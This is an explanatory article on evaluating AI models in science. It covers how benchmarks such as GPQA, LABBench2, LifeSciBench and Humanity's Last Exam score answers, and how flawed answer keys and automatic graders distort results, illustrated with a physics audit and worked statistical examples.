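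Two weeks after Galactica's public demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also gave fluent false answers, a weakness OpenAI described in its announcement. Within a year, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Its popularity shows that people will use a system that makes mistakes, but it isn't evidence that Galactica's articles were accurate.

### Did the critics ask the wrong questions?

Taylor's objection is partly right. In the paper, the team had advised against using Galactica for general knowledge outside science, and many of the outputs that people shared had nothing to do with research. But it does not apply equally to every example:

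| Request | Tester | Was it outside the model's domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on the gravitational constant and the transit of Venus | Davis | No. These are science topics, and the site offered encyclopedia articles. |
| Explanations of technical concepts | The Conversation | No. The testers asked about their own research fields. |
| The number of Pluto flybys | AI Weirdness | No, but the tester used a smaller model. |
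| An article about The Signpost | JPxG and colleagues | Largely. The paper advised against general knowledge, though the site offered encyclopedia articles. |
| Papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass | A Twitter user | Largely. The request assumed something false. |
| The number of giraffes that have flown to the Moon | AI Weirdness | Yes. No researcher needs to know this. |

Removing the doubtful cases removes most of the funny examples and leaves the more worrying ones. An astronomer would notice that seven transits of Venus in one decade is an error, but a student might not, and the website offered to answer that kind of request. Davis argued to LeCun at the time that if Meta did not want people to submit titles for encyclopedia articles, its home page should not have invited them to.

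Even the absurd requests are somewhat relevant. Shane argues that people looking for information often do not know whether it exists. A student could ask in good faith for a citation for the first proven room-temperature fusion. When Shane asked for one as a trick, the model supplied a date and a book, although nobody has achieved such fusion and the book does not exist.

LeCun's comparison with a driving assistant raises the separate problem of how people use the answers. Perhaps scientists who wrote with Galactica and corrected its mistakes would have produced good papers faster. The critics' examples do not rule this out, but the paper offers no evidence for it, since the team did not compare scientists working with and without the model. The writers in The Conversation also pointed out that an explanation only an expert can check is not much use to people who need the subject explained.

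### Why there is no failure rate

The outputs show that Galactica could write false articles about ordinary scientific topics. Like other selected examples, they don't give a failure rate, because readers of the posts couldn't know how many requests people had made. Some users found the site promising, but an article about bears in space was bound to spread further than a correct one about the speed of light.

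The two articles Davis checked are more informative because both topics were reasonable and Davis recorded what was right as well as what was wrong. Both articles had serious errors. Even if Davis had drawn the topics at random from everything scientists might ask, two failures out of two would show only that the failure rate was above 22%, at 95% confidence (0.22² is about 0.05), so the true rate could have been 30% or 100%.

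The critics also counted different things. According to The Decoder, Gary Marcus judged that 85% of the information in a Galactica biography of him was wrong. His figure covers the information within one article, while Black's "in all cases" refers to whole answers, any of which might have been mostly true. Neither claim can be compared with the 68.2% on equations to measure Galactica's reliability gap, because the tasks and units are different.

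To measure the gap, Meta would have needed specialists to mark the answers to a random sample of scientists' requests. Ng suggested limited-access trials, in which outsiders test a system before its public release. A few hundred researchers asking about their own work could have given Taylor's team the questions it wanted and an estimate of how often the answers were wrong.

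## From exam questions to research tasks: how scores change with the question

Meta tested Galactica mostly with exam questions, and many published science scores still come from such tests. Researchers have since built tests that are more like scientists' daily work, and models usually score lower on them.

An exam question about PCR, a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA, might be which of four changes would reduce unwanted copies, with a higher temperature at one step as the correct option. A colleague would be more likely to send a photograph of a failed result with the lab's instructions and ask what went wrong. To answer, a model has to read the photograph, find the faulty step and decide how much to explain. Grading is also harder, because several replies might be reasonable.

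### GPQA, an exam written by experts

GPQA, published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held a PhD or were studying for one. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and so did three people with expertise in other fields, who could search the web. The experts chose the reference answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, although the outsiders typically spent more than half an hour on a question. Developers usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and most outsiders got wrong.

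A program compares the model's letter with the reference answer, and the score is the share of answers that match. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If a model can reliably answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4 on average. A score of 86% could therefore come from a model that can reliably answer 81% of the questions.

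GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA's main set in 2023. By the end of 2025, Google had reported 91.9% on GPQA Diamond for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI had reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2, a difference of one question. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the test is no longer useful for ranking the best models. A model at that level gets about 16 questions wrong, and some of those may have wrong reference answers.

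### Questions from research projects

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) keeps the question-and-answer format but draws its questions from research. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, teams of experts described 43 research scenarios from their own work in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, then wrote 1,125 questions about them.

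In 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.60 and 0.75 on the SDE, depending on the field. It averaged 0.658 across the scenarios, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.637. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several stronger models since.

Scores on individual tasks differ much more than the averages do. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to a way of making it, which is almost the same as its GPQA score. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data. A chemist who wanted help with the second task would learn very little from either the GPQA score or the SDE average.

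SDE also tested models on whole projects, in which they proposed hypotheses, ran simulated or computational experiments and revised their ideas. Question scores did not always predict how well models did on these more realistic tasks, which were not always harder for them. Models did well on questions about retrosynthesis, but the routes they proposed in the project did not work. In a project on transition metal complexes, a class of chemical compounds, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best candidates among millions of possibilities, despite answering related questions badly.

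### Could memorised answers explain the difference?

GPQA has been public since 2023, so contamination could have raised models' scores on it. Rein and colleagues password-protected the files, asked users not to post the questions online and added a marker string that developers can use to filter the questions out of training data. These measures work only if users and developers cooperate.

For contamination alone to explain why GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but averaged about 66% on SDE, the model would need to have memorised about 59% of the GPQA Diamond questions. This assumes that it answered every memorised question correctly and the others with about 66% accuracy. Contamination on that scale would be hard to miss, although a smaller amount could still account for a few points. The rest of the gap would come from differences between the questions.

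Test designers have tried several ways to limit the problem. *LABBench2*, described below, asks for more obscure database entries than its predecessor, so that a model is less likely to know them from training. OpenAI has gone further with an internal test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to the system card, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the experiments come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. A model cannot have memorised an unpublished result, but outsiders cannot check the reference answers, and 21 results give only a rough score.

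### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. Its 2,457 questions covered practical tasks such as reading figures and correcting laboratory instructions, whereas most science tests of the time measured knowledge (Rodriques, 2024). But LAB-Bench was still a multiple-choice test, and its questions often included the figure or DNA sequence the model needed.

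As models approached or passed human scores on parts of LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, made a harder version with 1,912 tasks:

| Material | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Figures and tables | 603 | Read a value or pattern, sometimes after finding the paper |
| DNA and protein sequences | 400 | Analyse a sequence or design a piece of DNA |
| Patents and clinical trials | 241 | Find the right document and answer from it |
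| Research papers | 168 | Find the right paper and answer from its full text |
| Source quality | 150 | Explain why experts rejected a study as evidence |
| Supplementary files | 125 | Find information outside a paper's main text |
| Laboratory protocols | 125 | Find an error that an expert has planted |
| Databases | 86 | Retrieve an entry from a specialist database |
| Cloning | 14 | Plan a complete procedure for assembling DNA |

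Every model did worse on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, with accuracy differences of 26% to 46%. But several things changed at once: most of the questions are new, the model has to write its own answer, and it often has to find the source first.

Removing the options would lower scores even if nothing else changed. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options gets 70%. Without the options, it gets 60%. Options also help a model that partly knows an answer, because it can rule out the implausible ones. The overall drop therefore does not measure how much worse the models are at research.

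### LifeSciBench and its rubrics

In June 2026, OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks written by 173 scientists. Each scientist had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Just over half the tasks come with web links or files, such as microscope images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. The model gets one attempt at each task and cannot ask what the scientist meant.

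*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, gives each task its own rubric. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria in total, about 25 per task, each worth a set number of points. The benchmark reports a model's *score*, which is the average share of points it earns, and its *pass rate*, which is the share of tasks on which it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
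| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The paper acknowledges that OpenAI made both the test and the model that scored highest on it, GPT-Rosalind, which is designed for biology. The figures date from June, before OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a newer version in October.

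Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and more than 96% agreed they were realistic, well grounded and useful. This is good evidence about the questions but weaker evidence about the grading, which a program did with the rubrics. Liu and colleagues had experts score some of the answers as a check, but their results do not include how often the experts and the program agreed.

### What a pass mark does to a score

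Suppose each task has 20 criteria worth one point each, and a model meets 13 of them every time. Its score is 65%, but its pass rate is 0% because an answer needs 14 points to pass. If the model met one more criterion on each task, its score would rise to 70% and its pass rate to 100%.

The pass rate depends on how points are spread across the tasks, so an average score of 65% is compatible with any pass rate from 0% to about 93%. A model would reach the upper figure by earning exactly 70% on the tasks it passes and nothing on the others (0.65 ÷ 0.70).

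The pass mark also magnifies differences between models. GPT-Rosalind's score is 5.7 points (11%) higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate is 10.4 points (40%) higher, so a company could use the same results to claim either modest or dramatic progress.

Many of GPT-Rosalind's failed answers were partly correct. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Whether such answers are useful depends on the task. A scientist can quickly add a missing caveat to a literature summary, but a DNA design with one wrong section may ruin an experiment.

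One of the published tasks shows why a fixed pass mark cannot make this distinction. It supplies data on gene activity across a slice of cervical tumour and asks for the "1–2 most promising targeted therapies", with figures to support the recommended targets. The rubric gives credit for discussing five possible target proteins. The paper prints all the points for only one, but if the other four are worth the same, the rubric adds up to 100.

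On that assumption, an answer could recommend the two targets favoured in the rubric, name the right drugs, report the figures for both and stop there, as the question asked. It would lose 27 points for leaving out the other three proteins and 3 for not mentioning a different type of treatment. It could score at most 70, so any further deduction would make it fail. Another answer could describe all five proteins correctly but recommend neither favoured target nor its drug. It would lose 22 points and pass with 78.

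### Is the model weaker, or is the test harsher?

The tumour task supports one explanation for low scores on realistic tests, that the questions are vague and the rubrics require things the questions do not mention. Liu and colleagues deliberately left their questions somewhat open-ended to see whether a model gives the right amount of detail. They also had reviewers check for requirements that were not in the question. One task out of 750 is too few to tell how often the reviewers missed them.

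Scores may also depend on how strictly answers are graded. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks with a numerical answer, and acknowledges that stricter grading of exact answers may explain some of the shortfall. The model passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or links. It may be worse at handling files, but the two groups contain different tasks, and the ones with files might be harder for other reasons.

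A better test changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Laurent and colleagues did this by making three versions of a task for each figure or table. The model gets an image of the figure or table in the first version, gets the whole paper in the second, and has to find the paper itself in the third. Accuracy fell at each step. Harsher marking cannot explain the drop, because the required answer stays the same. The models could often read a figure but had trouble finding it.

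DNA sequences gave a similar result. Models did about as well when the sequence was in a file as when it was in the question, provided they could open the file, but did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves. For tasks with many valid answers, such as designing the short pieces of DNA that start a PCR, a program simulates the reaction and accepts any design that works, even if it differs from the expert's.

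OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks that involve raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that other tests rely on images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what scientists see at the bench. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the test.

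In one task, Astra counted bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another, it recognised two patterns in a PCR result but mixed up what they meant, so it chose the wrong colony, which would be marked wrong even under more generous grading.

DeepTech also describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which models choose recipes for chemical solutions and automated laboratories mix and measure them. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. The aim is clear and instruments measure the outcome, so vague wording probably didn't cause the drop. But real equipment is noisy, so even a good recipe may miss its target. Running a conventional optimisation program on the same machines would help show how much of the drop is due to the model.

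Hints are another way to find out why a model fails. In *LabBench*, a company test unrelated to FutureHouse's, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but often did not apply it unprompted. This suggests poor judgement about what matters, which is a weakness in a research assistant. It could also mean that the original request left out something a colleague would have explained. Since the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, a sensible alternative might lose marks.

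Human scores help settle such doubts. On *ABC-Bench*, a set of biosecurity tasks that require both biology and programming, biologists with PhDs and at least two years of coding experience averaged 24%. Grok 3 scored 53%, which would look mediocre without the human result. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) similarly reports that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of a virology test.

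Liu and colleagues do not report how scientists would score on LifeSciBench, so it is unclear whether a pass rate of 36.1% is better or worse than a specialist's. OpenAI could give a sample of the tasks to scientists who had not seen the rubrics and mark their answers with the same program. If the scientists passed most of the tasks, the models would have a real weakness, but if they also failed most of them, the questions or the marking would more likely be the problem.

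## Errors in the answer keys and the graders

In July 2025, FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were likely wrong. HLE is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A model that answers correctly still loses the mark if the reference answer is wrong or the grader fails to recognise a match. Such errors therefore explain some of the marked gap between AI and human experts that HLE's makers inferred from the low scores of early models.

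### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that had no images, using its own literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the reference answers and supported around 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on how the reader interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

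The way the benchmark's makers chose questions probably made the problem worse. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question could go forward only if leading models failed it. The makers logged more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

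A filter that removes the questions models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong reference answer. The models correctly answer 800 of the other 950, so the filter removes those 800. The models never match the 50 wrong reference answers, so all 50 questions stay. They now make up 25% of the 200 remaining questions, up from 5% of the original set.

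HLE's makers estimated a lower error rate than FutureHouse did. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and after a round of corrections estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counted against a question. The makers offer this as a reason for FutureHouse's higher estimate. They also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers cannot confirm by searching the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

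Even if only 15% of the reference answers are wrong, which is the lower estimate, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 85%. These errors hardly matter for a model with a low score. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the makers' own tests, and wrong reference answers could explain only a minority of its lost marks. For a model that scores 75%, they could explain more than half.

### Repairing the exam

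In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions in two stages. In Stage I, outside specialists judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which helped the team spot where they consistently disagreed with the reference answer. In-house experts then chose 668 questions to keep unchanged.

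In Stage II, two separate teams of specialists proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable. Models generated further proposals, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because nobody on the project had the necessary specialist knowledge.

One repaired question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

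Only 668 HLE questions passed unchanged, but this does not mean that the other 73% were wrong. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scoring. Uncertainty also varied widely by subject. Among the questions that did not pass Stage I, reviewers could confirm that the question itself was sound in more than 92% of cases in mathematics and biology, but only 30% in physics.

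The repairs raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40.4% to 48.2%. All seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 10. Nearly all of the improvement came from text questions where the team had changed the wording or the reference answer. GPT-5.2's score on those questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. That 38-point gain would raise the overall score by about 10 points if those questions made up about 26% of the test.

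The repairs did not reverse the order of any two models, so the original exam was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how strong each one was. It also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong when the reference answer was mistaken. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those scored, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than most of its rivals. Models also helped to identify and repair the faulty questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models' suggestions could have biased them towards answers that models tend to give.

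### Graders that reject correct answers

A correct reference answer is no help if the grader cannot recognise a match. PHYBench, a set of physics problems that range up to Olympiad level, has a question about three identical balls on a smooth table with a rope around them. A fourth ball rests on top, each ball has weight *P*, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The reference answer is √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that they are the same:

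*P*/(3√6) = √6*P*/(3 × 6) = √6*P*/18

The AI's answer and the answer key both equal about 0.136*P*, but PHYBench's grader gave the answer zero because it measures how many edits would turn one expression into the other. A program that substituted a number for *P* in both expressions and compared the results would have accepted the answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues found this case during a large audit led by Yale University (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026).

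A rule-based grader may also reject a correct answer because of a small difference in spacing or notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists examples such as "*f*(*x*)=2*x*" without the spaces in the reference answer, and "∞" where the reference has "+∞".

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements of how often automatic graders make mistakes. On mathematics, rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of which were equivalent to the reference answers.

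LLM judges cope better with unfamiliar notation but are more inclined to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Here is how those error rates would change the scores of two invented models:

| True accuracy | Score from the rule-based program | Score from the LLM judge |
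|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 30% | 27% | 49% |

The program lowers both scores. The judge lowers the strong model's score and raises the weak model's, which cuts the difference between them from 50 points to 25. These rates come from one judge on one test, and judges vary widely. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0%.

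Making a grader more lenient can make it accept more wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a program that accepts an answer if it contains the expected text or a listed alternative. The program's main fault was rejecting correct answers in unlisted wording. Adding alternatives would reduce these errors, but each one is "also a new way for a wrong answer to pass".

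### The physics audit

Ansari's team wanted to know why models scored badly on physics benchmarks when physicists were reporting good results with them. They tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite final answer. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three, which are the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (on research-level problems).

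Physics faculty and graduate researchers then looked for the cause of each apparent mistake. They recorded a *model error* if the question and reference answer were sound and the model was wrong. They recorded a *grader error* if the model was right and the grader rejected its answer. They recorded a *benchmark error* if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or if the reference answer was wrong.

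Some of the benchmark errors are easy to see. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance, speed or timing data. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to tell, and was marked wrong. An HLE question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos *θ* for two angles between stars. Since 1 − cos *θ* is never negative, the ratio cannot be negative, yet the reference answer is −√2. The writer made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the correct value is 2 − √2.

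| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| **Total** | **194** | **95** | **19** |

On the three sets from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent mistakes were not the model's. Across all six benchmarks, the model made only 19 of the 308 recorded errors, but that total mixes two kinds of count. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors reviewed every question in their sample and recorded the flawed ones whether or not the model had lost a mark. For the other four, they reviewed only rejected answers, which gives a more consistent figure of 12 model errors in 250 rejected answers, or 4.8%.

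The auditors repaired flawed questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt where they could and removed them from the other four sets. They then tested the models again with an LLM judge. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's scores, averaged over several attempts per question:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
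| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The original PHYBench scores also made two models look further apart than they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%, but after the corrections both scored about 90%. Most of the rejected answers in that audit were correct, so the apparent gap probably had more to do with how each model wrote its expressions than with its ability in physics.

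Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and chose the same category for 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the rest. In most of the disagreements, both reviewers thought the model was not at fault but differed on whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in 22 cases, or 11% of the 196. Both had seen a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them in the same direction.

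### What an audit of failures leaves out

The physicists auditing HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics saw a question only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at it. The model had up to five attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the other two. This saved the physicists a lot of work, but they could find only mistakes that had lowered the model's score. If a wrong reference answer matched the model's wrong answer, the question stayed in the test and the model's answer still counted as correct.

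Removing flawed questions also shrinks the denominator. On HLE-Physics, the model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116. The number of accepted answers fell slightly, from about 95.5 to about 91, so the 31-point rise comes entirely from the smaller denominator.

That is reasonable if the auditors look for flawed questions everywhere. It is misleading if they look only among the failures, as an invented test of 100 questions shows:

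| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Flawed questions | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **All questions** | **50** | **50** | **100** |

The model scores 50% on the whole test and 50% on the sound questions, so the flawed questions have not changed its score. Auditors who review only the 50 failures will find 15 flawed questions and remove them. The model's score then rises nine points to 59% (50 out of 85), because the 15 flawed questions on which it was marked correct are still counted.

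The physics audit contains evidence that models do get marks on flawed questions. The auditors reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found flaws in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61%, or 30.5 marks out of 50. At most 20 of those marks could have come from the sound questions, so at least 10.5 came from flawed ones. Some were probably deserved, since a model can guess a missing assumption and reach the intended answer, but an audit of only the failed answers would not have examined any of them.

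In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check the 20 bioengineering questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had got right, shuffled so that the reviewers would not know which were which. The reviewers wanted to change or remove 16 of the hard questions and change five of the easy ones. An audit of only the questions that models got wrong would have missed those five.

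This supports looking at failures first, because most of the flaws were there. It also gives a rough idea of how many flawed questions the physicists may have missed, since they did not review the 104 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed in the audit run. If a quarter of these, 26 questions, were flawed and the model had received full marks on all of them, removing them would reduce its corrected score from 78.7% to about 72%. That would leave most of the 31-point rise intact. The true share could be quite different, since 20 bioengineering questions are a small sample from another subject.

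The choice of questions may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. Auditors removed flawed questions that it had failed, and other models may have earned marks on some of them. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points after the audit, and part of that increase could come from the selection.

Other researchers use the same shortcut. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, manually checked the reference answers to questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two wrong reference answers in a high-school statistics exam and none in two other exams. It would have missed any wrong reference answer that two or more models also gave.

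### What the physics audit establishes

Some of the audit's findings do not depend on removing any questions. The simplest way to see this is to keep the full set and add only the correct answers that the grader had rejected:

| Benchmark | Questions | Accepted in the audit run | After adding grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 78 | 81 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 44 | 84 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 74 |
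| HLE-Physics | 202 | 104 | 108 |

The audit used separate runs, so these counts have different starting points from the published scores. They show that the grader was the main reason for the low results on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. On HLE-Physics, correcting the grader raises the count by only four questions, and the argument for a much higher score depends on the physicists' judgement that 86 other questions were flawed.

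CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence that faulty questions and reference answers lowered a score. The auditors reviewed all 50 questions, kept 49, and used the same grader before and after the audit. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and would still be 85.5% if the dropped question counted as a failure.

CritPt's official reference answers are not public, so the auditors solved the problems themselves. They had enough specialists for 56 of the 70. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 with the original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the 32.3% published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grading, but they cannot show which marks were wrong without the official answers. Each problem had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools if they verified the results,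 so a mistake made by both the reviewer and the model might have gone unnoticed.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are not strictly comparable, because the sets of questions differ and the repairs involved judgement. They add that the removed questions were not simply ones the model could not do, since in many cases its solution was correct and the reference answer was wrong.

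Press coverage made the improvement look larger. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported that one model went from around 32% on CritPt to 94.4%. The lower figure is an average over attempts, while the higher one counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The article labels the second figure and warns that the question sets differ. The corrected average, which is the relevant number for someone who asks a question once, is 87.5%.

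Only 12 of 250 rejected answers were model errors, but this is not an error rate either. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the audit left out any question that had been answered correctly even once, although a model that solves a problem once in five attempts is unreliable. In the corrected tests, GPT-5.6-Sol failed at least three attempts out of four on 45 of the 462 questions (about 10%), and on 19 of 116 for HLE-Physics.

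Ansari and colleagues found that, in these 45 questions, the model sometimes did the physics correctly but answered a different question. One problem was to add three symmetry factors, which count equivalent ways of drawing a particle diagram. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead.

In other cases, the model overlooked a possibility the question allowed. It accepted a claim that a material is always a superconductor, although the question included the case where electrons cannot move between sites and no current can flow. It also used valid results where they did not apply. In a problem about an exploding projectile, it treated the fragments' landing positions as if the fragments had all landed at once.

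Scientists would want to know about mistakes like these, but they were hidden in the original scores among hundreds of faulty marks. The corrected scores cover only well-defined problems with a checkable final answer. When the team gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any.

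## Scoring long answers fact by fact against systematic reviews

The physicists could audit GPT-5.6-Sol because each problem had one final answer. A question such as whether talking therapy helps cancer patients sleep needs a paragraph covering several outcomes and the certainty of each result. SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues built at Princeton University with doctors in Brazil, scores such paragraphs one fact at a time. Its more than 9,200 questions come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. For each review, researchers search for every study that meets criteria set in advance, then weigh the results together.

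### From a review to a question and a list of facts

Every Cochrane review states its objectives in one section and its conclusions in another. GPT-5 rewrites the objectives as a question, and the conclusions become the reference answer. An AI system gets only the question and has to write a paragraph-length conclusion. For example, an October 2025 Cochrane review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer found 21 trials with 2,431 participants. The review concluded that the therapy may bring small improvements in how patients rate their insomnia, and that most of the evidence was of low or very low certainty.

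Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% faithful to the objectives and 96% clear and answerable. One of the failures concerned a review of stem cell injections for arthritic knees. There was also a plan to keep the review up to date, and GPT-5 worked this into the question by asking how a regularly updated review could keep the evidence current.

GPT-5.1 then splits each sentence of both conclusions into separate statements, called atomic facts, and replaces phrases such as "this treatment" with the treatment's name. A smaller model adds missing conditions, deletes duplicates, and removes statements from the AI system's conclusion that are unrelated to the question.

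Doctors checked 469 of these facts and judged 96.4% faithful to the original sentence. In one of the exceptions, an AI system had written that "some studies" of melatonin noted less toxicity from chemotherapy, but the extracted fact was a more general association. In rare cases, the scoring software can therefore overstate a claim and then penalise the AI system for the overstatement.

How finely the software splits a sentence also affects the score. An answer might contain five correct statements and one sentence that wrongly promises less pain, fatigue and nausea. The score is 83% (five of six facts correct) if that sentence counts as one fact, but 63% (five of eight) if it counts as three. SciConBench's instructions favour the finer split.

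### How the score works

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compares each fact in the AI system's conclusion with the review and gives it one of three labels:

- *Supported* means that the fact follows from the review without further assumptions.
- *Contradicted* means that the fact conflicts with the review.
- *Not supported* means that the review neither confirms nor contradicts the fact.

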